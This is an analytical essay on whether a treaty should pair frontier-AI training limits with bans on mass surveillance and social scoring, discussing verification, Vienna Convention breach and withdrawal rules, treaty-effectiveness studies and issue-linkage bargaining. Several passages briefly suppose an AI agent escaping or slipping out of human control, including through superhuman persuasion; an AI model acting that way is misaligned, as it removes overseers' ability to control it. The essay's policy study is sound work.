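Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Without full access, inspectors could not show that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. By contrast, the great powers limited large warships between the world wars because spies could count ships without access to naval bases.

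A training cluster has some of the warship's advantages. It is large, and inspectors can check some facts about it without learning its secrets. Current training methods need chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables between chips, then check the cables rather than the model. The remaining secrets are valuable, especially the finished model, which a spy could copy. Military work on the same chips adds to the risk. Because superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals would demand a very high τ_min.

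An intelligence agency's database is harder to inspect. To learn whether the agency watches everybody or only a few suspects, an inspector has to know whom it searches for, and that list is what the agency most needs to protect, since it may name informants and foreign spies. A ban based on numbers, such as the size of the face register, would help because an inspector could check a total without reading any names. But the agency could hide a second register on another computer, and only a search of the whole building would find it.

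Coe and Vaynman expect the risk to be greatest where inspections involve a government's internal security. An ordinary police force is easier to inspect than a spy agency because it already has to show much of its evidence in court.

The theory is less discouraging about use bans than this suggests. It concerns states that fear each other's cheating, and a government that scores its own citizens gains little military advantage over other states. Other governments may therefore accept weak monitoring, because the people who need it to be strong are those under surveillance, and they don't negotiate treaties. National judges and auditors with security clearance can check compliance instead of foreign inspectors, and they are much less likely to pass secrets to a rival.

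Both limits can change. Coe and Vaynman attribute the American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly to a change in how risky the two sides thought inspections were. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can lead adversaries to accept intensive verification. For AI, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, use past cooperation to suggest what the two countries could verify together.

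### What joint verification would save

Supporters of a combined treaty can argue that one system of incident reports, whistleblower channels and audits would cost less than two. The argument is strongest for whistleblower channels, because a secure channel works the same way whether the caller has seen a hidden data centre or an illegal police database. The whistleblower clause in MIRI's draft cancels confidentiality agreements and offers asylum to informants and their families. If the treaty banned mass surveillance as well, the same clause would cover a police employee who reported it.

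Combining incident reports is less certain to save work. The reporting arrangements in the Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, could easily include a category for wrongful arrests. However, someone must act on an escaped AI agent within hours, while investigating wrongful arrests may take months. A shared office would need separate queues, or thousands of individual complaints could delay its response to an urgent warning.

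Audits for use bans and audits for catastrophic-risk prohibitions overlap least. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that American AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors may learn that a model can track faces, but they have no right to enter a police station and read its search logs. The most expensive parts of compute verification, such as sensors, trusted computers for reruns and inspectors in data centres, also don't help detect breaches of a use ban. Joint verification would probably save money on receiving reports but not on investigating them.

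Combining the channels also carries the same political risk as combining the bans, because a government that objects to complaints about its police could block reports of illegal training too.

### Rules for the inspectors

The other argument for covering both subjects in one treaty is that verification can itself violate rights. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and that lie detectors might make interviews more useful but are open to abuse. They suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing, using technology that keeps data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

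Under the research controls in MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who once did restricted work, and the technical body could monitor where they are employed. A scientist's home government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That might protect the scientist from foreign interrogators, but it would discourage the scientist from revealing what that government had done. While inspectors wait to enter a suspected site, officials may search people who leave it.

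The draft's confidentiality rules also conflict. Challenge inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Personal details from a training dataset or an interview could therefore reach US and Chinese intelligence services. The draft is meant to protect sensitive information, but no clause forbids those services from using it for other purposes.

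Rights rules must therefore bind inspectors. At a minimum, a treaty should require inspectors to use personal data only for verification and to delete it after a fixed period. It should also give people an independent body to complain to, because international officials usually have immunity from national courts.

But this does not show that the treaty must also contain use bans. A treaty against superintelligence could strictly limit what its inspectors do with a scientist's private messages and still leave every government free to read them for its own purposes.

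## What happens when a state breaks or leaves the treaty

Even with evidence of a breach, the other parties can do little to punish a state that breaks a use ban. If a state breaks a limit on frontier AI, its rivals may be tempted to break it too.

### Breaking the treaty in return

Trade treaties rely on reciprocity. If one country raises a tariff it had promised to keep low, its partner can raise one in return. Exporters in the first country then lose money and complain to their government. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with human rights treaties, under which states exchange no benefits and have no comparable interest in each other's compliance.

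Suppose state X, a party to a combined treaty, breaks it by scoring its citizens. State Y could score its own citizens in response, but this would harm people in Y and put no pressure on X. Hathaway (2002) points out in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* that states have little incentive to police such violations, because a government that mistreats its own people does not directly harm other states.

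A secret training run endangers other states. If state X trains a banned model, state Y has to fear that X will gain a military advantage or lose control of the system, and Y may stop complying in order to keep up. That prospect might deter X if X only wants a head start. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents believe, a race would also make Y less safe, so X may doubt that Y would join one.

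*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore relies more on coercion than on reciprocity. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. A party may also take "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and may not be a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

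In a combined treaty, these clauses should apply only to the part on frontier AI, because few governments would join a treaty that let another state bomb their computers over a social scoring scheme.

### Reservations

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 contains the default rules on joining, breaking and leaving treaties. China is a party. The United States never ratified it, but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Many of the rules apply only where a treaty doesn't set a different one, so drafters can replace them.

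Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation must not conflict with a treaty's object and purpose. This rule is harder to apply to a treaty with two purposes. If a state used a reservation to exclude the surveillance ban, it could argue that the treaty's main purpose was to prevent catastrophe and that its reservation didn't affect that purpose. Another state could reply that the parties had meant the treaty to protect rights as well as prevent catastrophe.

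There may be no judge to decide between them. Under Article 20, each of the other parties normally decides for itself whether to accept the reservation, and a party that raises no objection within twelve months counts as having accepted it. The reservation needs every party's acceptance only if few states negotiated the treaty and each joined on the condition that all the others would apply the whole text. An agreement between the United States and China might meet these conditions, but a treaty negotiated by 150 states would not.

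Reservations are also reciprocal under Article 21, so if state X excludes a clause, state Y no longer owes X the duty in that clause. This discourages rivals from making reservations to a training limit, because X cannot keep the right to train larger models without giving Y the same right. It does not discourage reservations to a surveillance ban, because Y gains nothing from being free to watch its own population.

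### State X trains a banned model

Suppose a combined treaty has a frontier part that limits training, a rights part that bans mass surveillance, and no rules of its own about breach. State Y learns that state X has secretly trained a model above the limit. May Y suspend the frontier part, the rights part, or both?

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention applies to a *material breach*, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Exceeding the central training limit would qualify. Y then has three possible routes:

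- **With all the other parties.** By unanimous agreement, they may suspend or terminate the treaty, in whole or in part, either with X alone or among everyone.
- **As a specially affected party.** Y may suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, in its relations with X.
- **As any party.** Y may suspend the treaty for itself if it is the kind of treaty in which one state's material breach "radically changes the position of every party".

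A single ally of X could prevent unanimity. As X's main rival, Y could call itself specially affected and refuse to admit X's inspectors. But this route would not allow Y to train a large model of its own, because Y owes the training limit to every party and cannot train a model in relation to X alone. The third route suits the case better because X's possession of a banned model changes the position of every state that kept to the limit, so Y may suspend the frontier part.

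The words "in whole or in part" seem to let Y suspend the surveillance ban as well, but Article 60(5) bars states from suspending clauses that protect people in "treaties of a humanitarian character". For example, a state may not mistreat prisoners of war because its enemy did so first. Lawyers generally read the rule as covering human rights treaties too. The law on countermeasures, which governs how a state may respond to another's wrongdoing, also forbids responses that violate fundamental human rights.

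Y's lawyers might still argue that a treaty mainly about chips and training runs does not have a humanitarian character, especially if their government had never liked the surveillance ban. They should probably lose, because the rule covers particular provisions and a surveillance ban plainly protects people.

X could use the same rule against Y by arguing that a limit meant to prevent human extinction also protects people, so nobody may suspend the frontier part either. This argument is weaker because a training limit looks much more like arms control, but putting human rights in the same treaty would make it easier to raise.

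Now suppose X respects the training limit but uses cameras to identify its whole population. Y could not easily use this as an excuse to train a banned model. X's surveillance does not specially affect Y unless it targets Y's citizens, and it does not radically change the position of every party. The other parties could still suspend the frontier part by unanimous agreement, but they would have little reason to free X from the training limit.

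The default procedure is also far too slow, because the cluster of 16,000 chips in the earlier example could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft in less than two days. Under Article 65, Y must notify the other parties and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If X objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, either side can request conciliation.

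Article 60(4) allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach. A combined treaty should therefore state that a breach of the frontier part does not permit any party to suspend the rights part, and should give frontier disputes deadlines measured in days.

States may respond less drastically than the law allows. Finke notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, after accusing the United States of non-compliance. The United States responded by withholding data, but both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Both already had large arsenals, so a few more warheads would not have given either side the decisive advantage that a banned AI model might.

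### How states leave

A state can leave a treaty under the treaty's own exit clause or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice.

In August 1997, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Evatt's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR* notes that no state had done so since the covenant came into force in 1976. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)* concluded that no party can leave. The committee reasoned that the drafters must have omitted an exit clause deliberately, because they put one in the covenant's Optional Protocol, which they negotiated at the same time.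 It also reasoned that the rights "belong to the people living in the territory", so a government cannot take them away by withdrawing. North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee.

Other rights treaties do allow withdrawal, including the convention against racial discrimination and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The table compares them with several security and environmental treaties and two proposals for frontier AI.

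| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Conditions for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events that threaten the state's supreme interests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | The same |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | The same, but a party to an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 12 months | None after the first three years |
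| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events; the state must give up or disable its AI chips |
| Convention against racial discrimination | 12 months | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | About 3 months | None |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Withdrawal not allowed | |

Finke surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For a limit on training computation, he recommends an initial five-year period, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

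Finke also recommends letting a state leave early on four months' notice. He mainly worries that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

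MIRI is more concerned about withdrawal. If one country left and raced towards superintelligence, others might follow, so MIRI's draft treaty would require a departing state to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The state would also remain subject to Protective Actions. Leaving would therefore not help a state catch up with a country outside the treaty, because it would lose the chips it needed. It is doubtful that a determined government would hand them over, however. MIRI suggests stronger options, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters.

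Something similar to Finke's scenario happened in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, mainly because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, notice from any one party would end the treaty for all of them. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

### One exit clause for both parts

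Under Article 44(1) of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. Suppose a combined treaty copies Finke's exit clause, and a country outside the treaty starts building an enormous data centre. A member state, Y, gives four months' notice so that its companies can keep up. When the notice expires, the treaty also stops barring Y's police from identifying everyone in a crowd, although nothing about surveillance has changed.

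A dispute over a use ban can also weaken the catastrophic-risk prohibitions. If the government of X wants face recognition in every city after a terrorist attack, it may look to the treaty's exit clause. Such clauses usually require extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter, which in a combined treaty includes surveillance. Once X leaves, foreign inspectors lose access to its data centres, and rivals who suspect that the cameras are only a pretext may leave as well. A fixed term carries a similar risk, because a disagreement about training limits when the treaty is up for renewal after five years would end the surveillance ban too.

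Drafters could protect the rights part by forbidding withdrawal from the whole treaty. But Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that doesn't preserve enough of their sovereignty, and the option of leaving encourages them to join.

Under general treaty law, Article 44(3) may let a state drop only the affected clauses if circumstances change fundamentally. Finke thinks such a change could occur if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. However, Article 62 excludes changes the parties foresaw, and negotiators would surely discuss this one.

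The state must also show that accepting those clauses was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent. This might be impossible if the combined treaty was made possible by issue linkage, in which states accept some clauses in exchange for others. For example, if Y accepted the surveillance ban only because X accepted the training limit, X cannot drop the limit and still hold Y to the ban.

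Drafters can avoid most of these problems by giving each part its own exit clause, which Article 44(1) allows. The frontier part could have a short notice period, while the rights part could allow no withdrawal. If a state still left the rights part, Article 43 would preserve its duties under other international law, including its duty to respect the right to privacy under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

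### Evidence that treaties change behaviour

The exit clause matters less if states ignore their treaties. Lawyers long assumed, with little systematic evidence, that states mostly comply. Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation.

Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better records than those that had not, but violations were common. About 47% of the countries with the worst recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention at the time, compared with 50% of countries with no recorded genocide. After accounting for other influences, Hathaway found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices, and several that appeared to be associated with worse ones. Among fully democratic countries, however, ratification was associated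 with better practices.

She suggested that ratifying can relieve pressure on a government to make harder changes, because the government gets credit for joining when nobody checks its conduct. But she warned that worse governments may be more inclined to ratify, and that outsiders may simply learn more about violations in countries that ratify.

Later research supports some of these doubts. In 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had become stricter over time, so conduct that earned a country a moderate score in the 1980s would earn a worse one later. Because more countries had ratified by then, the treaties looked harmful. Once he corrected for the stricter standard, ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better treatment of prisoners. Other researchers found very little evidence of the rewards that governments supposedly receive for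 ratifying.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons used statistics and case studies to conclude that ratifying a human rights treaty improves rights on average. She attributes this mainly to people inside the country, who can use the treaty in court or in political campaigns, rather than to pressure from the UN or other states. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) accept that she demonstrates improvements in some countries, but note that she concentrates on transitional democracies, where such people have some room to act.

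A leader's hold on power may matter too. *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* by Conrad and Ritter (2013) found that the torture convention improved protection under politically secure leaders but had no effect under insecure ones. They reason that an insecure leader represses people to stay in power, while a secure one has more to fear from the courts.

The broadest study, which Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, covers far more than human rights. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaty effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported enough detail to combine their results statistically. Hoffman said in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that these covered 53 treaties.

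*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on human rights, security, the environment, humanitarian matters or the sea. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including more child labour, but this finding needs caution because nearly every country has ratified the convention, leaving few others for comparison.

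Outside trade and finance, enforcement measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body were the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. But other research has found an association between regular reporting to human rights committees and better practices, so reporting may still be worth having.

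The timing of the effects is also surprising, because they were largest when states signed, much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating a treaty may influence governments more than the legal duties do. Alternatively, governments may sign treaties when they already intend to change.

### Applying the evidence to AI

The findings on rights treaties apply fairly well to use bans. A ban on social scoring would probably help most in a country where tenants can sue a city and newspapers can report the case, and much less where the courts obey the government.

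Findings about a treaty's average effect across countries transfer badly to catastrophic-risk prohibitions. If a hundred countries ratify a surveillance ban and half of them improve, the treaty has done a great deal of good, but a ban on superintelligence with as many members may fail completely if one member able to build it cheats. The Hoffman synthesis also left out treaties between only two countries, which excludes the American-Soviet arms agreements that most resemble a deal between Washington and Beijing.

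The finding on enforcement applies to both parts of the treaty, but the penalties may not. Expelling a state for mass surveillance would also release it from the training limit, which would endanger everyone else. Expulsion can also hurt the state's own people. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. Six months later, Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and its residents could no longer bring complaints about new violations to the European Court of Human Rights.

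The parties to a combined treaty could instead punish violations of its use bans by restricting the violator's access to AI chips. This is perhaps the best enforcement argument for combining the two kinds of prohibition, because rights treaties usually provide nothing so valuable that can be withheld. But a state that lost its supply would have less reason to stay in the treaty and more reason to smuggle chips or make its own. The parties would have to decide whether stopping a surveillance programme was worth that risk.

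## Whether a package wins or loses states

A treaty can withhold chips or other benefits only from states that care about belonging to it. Supporters of a combined treaty expect it to attract more members than two separate treaties, because each government would find something it wanted. Bargaining theory shows how this can work, but also how adding a second ban can drive away a state that would have accepted the first.

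### How two failures can make a deal

Suppose state A hopes to build its own AI industry. It would lose 1 unit from a limit on frontier training but gain 3 from a ban on mass surveillance. State B fears a catastrophe, so it would gain 3 from the limit, but it would lose 1 from the ban because its police want to keep their cameras. No agreement is worth 0 to either state. If the limit and the ban are separate treaties and each needs both states, A blocks the limit and B blocks the ban. A single treaty containing both is worth 2 to each state, so both sign.

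Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, explained such deals with the economics of exchange, in which people trade because they value things differently. But they also noted that in most well-known proposals to link issues, a country with bargaining power on one subject was trying to use it to win on another. Around 1970, for example, the Nixon administration tied the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports. A state that controls the supply of AI chips could put similar pressure on a buyer to give up surveillance.

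In 1980, the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished tactical links between issues, which serve only as bargaining moves, from substantive links, which rest on a shared understanding of how the issues are connected. A surveillance ban and a training limit are mostly linked tactically, because face matching needs so little computation that a training limit would hardly affect it. Superhuman persuasion is a better candidate for a substantive link, since the same system could both violate people's rights and help an AI escape human control.

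A could forbid surveillance at home without B's agreement, so it needs some other reason to value the treaty's ban at 3. A report on AI red lines by ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression organisation, suggests some. When large American companies promised to stop selling face recognition to the police, the promises seemed to cover only the United States, and a ban in one place can leave the market to sellers from elsewhere. A might therefore want B to stop its own companies from exporting the technology. A treaty could also make a ban harder to repeal, which matters because some American cities have reversed theirs. But if these benefits were worth only 0.5 to A, the package would be worth −0.5 and A would refuse it.

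### The state that refuses the package

Another state, D, hosts frontier developers and closely monitors its own population. It fears an AI system that nobody controls, so it values the limit at 2, but it values the surveillance ban at −4.

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Ban alone | +3 | −1 | −4 |
| Limit and ban | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Limit and a weaker ban | +0.5 | +2 | +0.5 |

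D would join a treaty containing only the limit, but it refuses the package. The limit was worth 3 to B only if the states able to build frontier AI joined. If it is worth 0.5 without D, the package is worth −0.5 to B, so B leaves too. Adding the ban, which was meant to bring in A, therefore loses the other two members, B and D.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, describes how adding issues or parties to a negotiation can create, shrink or destroy the *zone of possible agreement*, the range of deals that every side prefers to no deal.

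More generally, state *i* accepts a package if

L_i + U_i + T_i > R_i

where L_i is the value of the limit to that state, U_i is the value of the use ban, T_i is any side payment it receives (negative if it pays), and R_i is what it expects if it refuses. One state's payment is another's receipt, so the payments add up to zero. The package can therefore satisfy everyone only if its total value is greater than the total of what the states expect from refusing.

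In the example, the package is worth 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 in total. If the alternative is no treaty, side payments can make the package worthwhile for all three states. A and B could each give D 1.2 units, perhaps as money, chips or access to safe models, leaving them with 0.8 each and D with 0.4. But if B and D can sign the limit without A, B expects 3 from refusing the package and D expects 2. Side payments then can't make the package worthwhile for both, because they expect 5 between them from refusing and the package is worth only 2 in total.

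A can therefore get its ban only if B and D need its cooperation. They might need it if their developers could move to A, or if the talks worked by consensus and A was prepared to block them. The Netherlands has unusually strong leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country with no chip industry, no large data centres and no veto has much less. Once D has its limit, A has nothing left to trade, so rights advocates have good reason to insist on a package from the start.

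Instead of paying D, negotiators could weaken the ban. Suppose an exemption for intelligence services cuts D's loss from 4 to 1.5 and A's gain from 3 to 1.5. All three states now prefer the package to no treaty, as the last row of the table shows. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar exemption for national security. ARTICLE 19 urges campaigners to reject red lines with such exceptions, and cites a warning that exemptions "can swallow any rule". If A's government listened to its campaigners and valued the weaker ban at only 0.5, A would leave.

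Real negotiators do not have a table of numbers, and D has an incentive to exaggerate its loss from the ban, since a larger loss would justify a larger payment. Sebenius lists the need for information, unintended complexity and the cost of negotiating among the practical problems that can upset such calculations. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, also note that earlier writers had stressed the higher negotiating costs. In their account, countries that link two issues force themselves to negotiate on both. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, compare such a requirement with letting countries choose different partners for different issues. D would clearly prefer the second arrangement, which an optional protocol would allow.

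### What linkage has achieved

The best evidence that packages work comes from trade. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, studied American attempts to open Japanese and European markets to farm products between 1970 and 1999. Farmers in both places were well organised and politically powerful, so success was unlikely. Davis compared 267 cases, each about a commodity under negotiation. Some talks covered only farm products, while others were part of a larger round in which governments had to accept or reject the results on agriculture, industry and services together.

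Major liberalisation was substantially more likely in these all-or-nothing packages, for both Japan and Europe. The link between subjects is weaker when they share an agenda but each can finish at its own pace. Davis's explanation is that a firm package changes domestic politics, because manufacturers who want to export have to support farm reform to get their own deal. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, Japan agreed in 1993 to end its ban on rice imports. At a regional trade meeting in 1998, where the talks covered several sectors but participation was voluntary, Japan rejected American demands to cut its quotas and tariffs on fish.

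Boram Lee, a political scientist, likewise notes that the United States has long linked issues to build domestic support for trade agreements. For AI, frontier developers inside D might play the part of the manufacturers, since they might want a treaty that restrained their foreign rivals. Some would then have to lobby their own government to give up mass surveillance, and they would face opposition from intelligence agencies rather than farmers. Japan could reduce farmers' losses by spending more in rural areas, but it is hard to think of a payment that would compensate a government for losing a tool that helps keep it in power.

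Military alliances are a closer comparison for frontier AI because the stakes include national survival. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on both successful and failed alliance talks in Europe between 1860 and 1945. The failed talks matter because a study of signed treaties alone cannot show whether linkage helped states to sign. Poast matched similar negotiations with and without an offer of trade cooperation, and found that the offer substantially increased the chance of agreement. In an earlier version of the research, the increase was 36 percentage points.

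Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, asked whether linkage also helps states keep their promises. He looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are so prone to invasion that allies are reluctant to defend them. Trade provisions made alliances with these states more credible.

Both results support offering a reluctant state something it wants. D does not want a surveillance ban, so an offer comparable to those in the alliance talks Poast studied would be trade or technology in return for joining the limit. His findings are therefore better evidence for side payments than for adding use bans, except where the reluctant state resembles A.

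### Human rights clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements already make a government's economic benefits depend on how it treats its people. Hafner-Burton (2005), in *Trading Human Rights*, distinguished "hard" clauses, which let a partner withdraw benefits after violations, from "soft" ones, which only state principles. She compared repression in 177 states between 1972 and 2002 on a five-point scale based on reports of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. She accounted for each state's earlier level of repression, wealth, trade and democracy.

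States in agreements with hard clauses became somewhat less repressive. The worst abusers had an estimated 40% chance of remaining in the worst category the following year with a hard clause, compared with 47% without one. Soft clauses had no reliable effect, and neither did ratifying the main human rights treaties on torture and civil rights.

Hafner-Burton's case studies suggest how the clauses work. The European Community suspended cooperation with Togo over violations of democratic and human rights principles, and resumed it only after the government took significant steps, including adopting a new electoral code and holding new elections. Pakistan passed a law against child labour while the Community was considering an import ban. But Zimbabwe gave up the benefits rather than reform, and she lists China and Russia as cases where the other side lacked the will to apply real pressure.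 This is discouraging for a frontier AI treaty, since China is one of the two countries it most needs.

Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, challenged Hafner-Burton's statistical result. They argued that a government accepts a hard clause only if it already expects to comply, because otherwise it risks sanctions and embarrassment for no extra trade, so the clauses would appear mainly where they aren't needed. Using 249 agreements and 174 countries, they first reproduced something close to Hafner-Burton's finding. They then matched country-years with hard clauses to country-years without them that were similar in trade, democracy and ratification of human rights treaties. The effect disappeared in the matched data.

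If they are right, D stays out, as the example predicts, because it sees that other states could enforce the surveillance ban. The states that join the ban are then mostly those that would have respected it anyway.

One of their own examples, however, suggests that a state may accept a hard clause it doesn't expect to be enforced. The EU's agreement with Egypt calls respect for human rights an "essential element", and Hafner-Burton gives the EU's Mediterranean agreements as examples of hard clauses. They nonetheless describe the Egyptian agreement as containing no reference to human rights, and contrast it with the EU's agreement with Chile, which has a hard clause. The Egyptian agreement stayed in force after hundreds of protesters were killed in Cairo in August 2013. Egypt may have accepted the clause because it didn't expect the EU to enforce it. D might join a combined AI treaty for the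 same reason, which would preserve the limit but leave the surveillance ban unenforced.

In 1975 the Soviet Union rejected one package that included human rights and accepted another. In January it rejected a trade agreement with the United States after Congress had made normal tariffs conditional on free emigration. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. In August the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, which combined respect for human rights with Western acceptance of Europe's post-war borders, which it badly wanted. The act was not legally binding, and Soviet leaders probably expected to ignore its rights provisions. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon founded groups to hold their governments to those provisions. A promise that seems empty can therefore still be useful to people inside a country, although many of those dissidents went to prison.

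### What legitimacy could add

The other argument for a package is that it would make the treaty more legitimate, meaning that people would be more likely to accept it as fair and rightfully made even when they have to give something up. A treaty on frontier models alone could look like a deal between a few powerful states and companies. Including rules on surveillance and social scoring would give everyone else a stake in it.

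Use bans could bring useful support to a treaty on catastrophic risk. A state without frontier laboratories might refuse to host a data centre for a company trying to escape the treaty's limit on AI development. Campaign groups could report violations and press parliaments to ratify. Voters who see little point in a rule about superintelligence may care about cameras in their street. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A surveillance ban might win over some senators who care about civil liberties, but it might also lose others who are close to the intelligence agencies.

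Some prominent people would welcome a broader agenda. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) calls for an inclusive global dialogue and wants AI safety "broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who warn about losing control of AI, and Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, who are better known for criticising the harm AI already does. Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute on AI safety and governance, also signed.

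It is encouraging that people with such different concerns could agree on a page of text, but agreeing did not require any of them to give anything up. An agenda can also keep growing. The Elders' agenda, for example, covers security, rights, and the electricity and water that data centres use. Each added subject may bring new supporters, but it may also create another state like D.

Civil society groups argue that representation is valuable in itself. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, an organisation that helps other non-profits use AI, describes its work as bringing excluded voices into policy debates and turning ethical principles into accountability. A treaty that binds people everywhere has a stronger claim on them if they helped write it. This is a good argument for including more states and groups in the negotiations,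 but it doesn't settle whether rights-based bans and catastrophic-risk prohibitions belong in the same treaty.

ARTICLE 19 also favours broad coalitions, and would include investors and independent researchers as well as human rights groups. But its report offers only limited support for a combined treaty. It concentrates on face recognition and other biometric technology, and describes campaigns to ban large language models as "relatively less mature". It also warns that demanding a complete ban from a government that has already invested in surveillance may end the discussion or lead to a permissive law, so campaigners may do better to ask for a moratorium first.

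ARTICLE 19 worries that permissive rules can encourage and legitimise the technology that campaigners oppose. For rights advocates, a surveillance ban full of exemptions could therefore be worse than no ban. This is a problem for anyone who hopes such a ban will make a frontier treaty more popular, because the exemptions that bring in D may drive away the campaigners whose support was meant to give the treaty legitimacy.

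The case for a narrow treaty rests on the few states that matter most. If the United States and China agree on AI's deadliest risks and little else, as the July commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy suggests, each added subject risks losing them. With both in the treaty, the chip restrictions in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft might bring in nearly every other country even if the treaty had little legitimacy, at least while the two governments agreed and controlled the supply of chips. A broader treaty would need fewer threats, but the two governments would have to sign it first. In the example, D would accept the full package only if legitimacy were worth more than 2 to it.

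### The nuclear prohibition treaty as a test

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that a broad humanitarian coalition can bring a treaty into force without the most powerful states. Its supporters shifted the debate from the strategic balance between nuclear powers to what the weapons do to people. The treaty, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, forbids developing, testing, possessing or using nuclear weapons, or threatening to use them. It entered into force in January 2021.

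The treaty now has 75 parties and a further 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). These 101 states are more than half of the world's states. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 71% of all states as supportive, including some that have not signed. All 54 African states are among these supporters.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, nor have any of the 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Twenty-nine of the umbrella states are in Europe, where the treaty has only five parties: Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See. The nuclear-armed states are spending heavily to modernise and expand their arsenals.

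The parties to the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that they condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join. They adopted a joint declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but did not settle its long-term funding. The states that carried out the tests are not parties, so the treaty cannot require them to pay.

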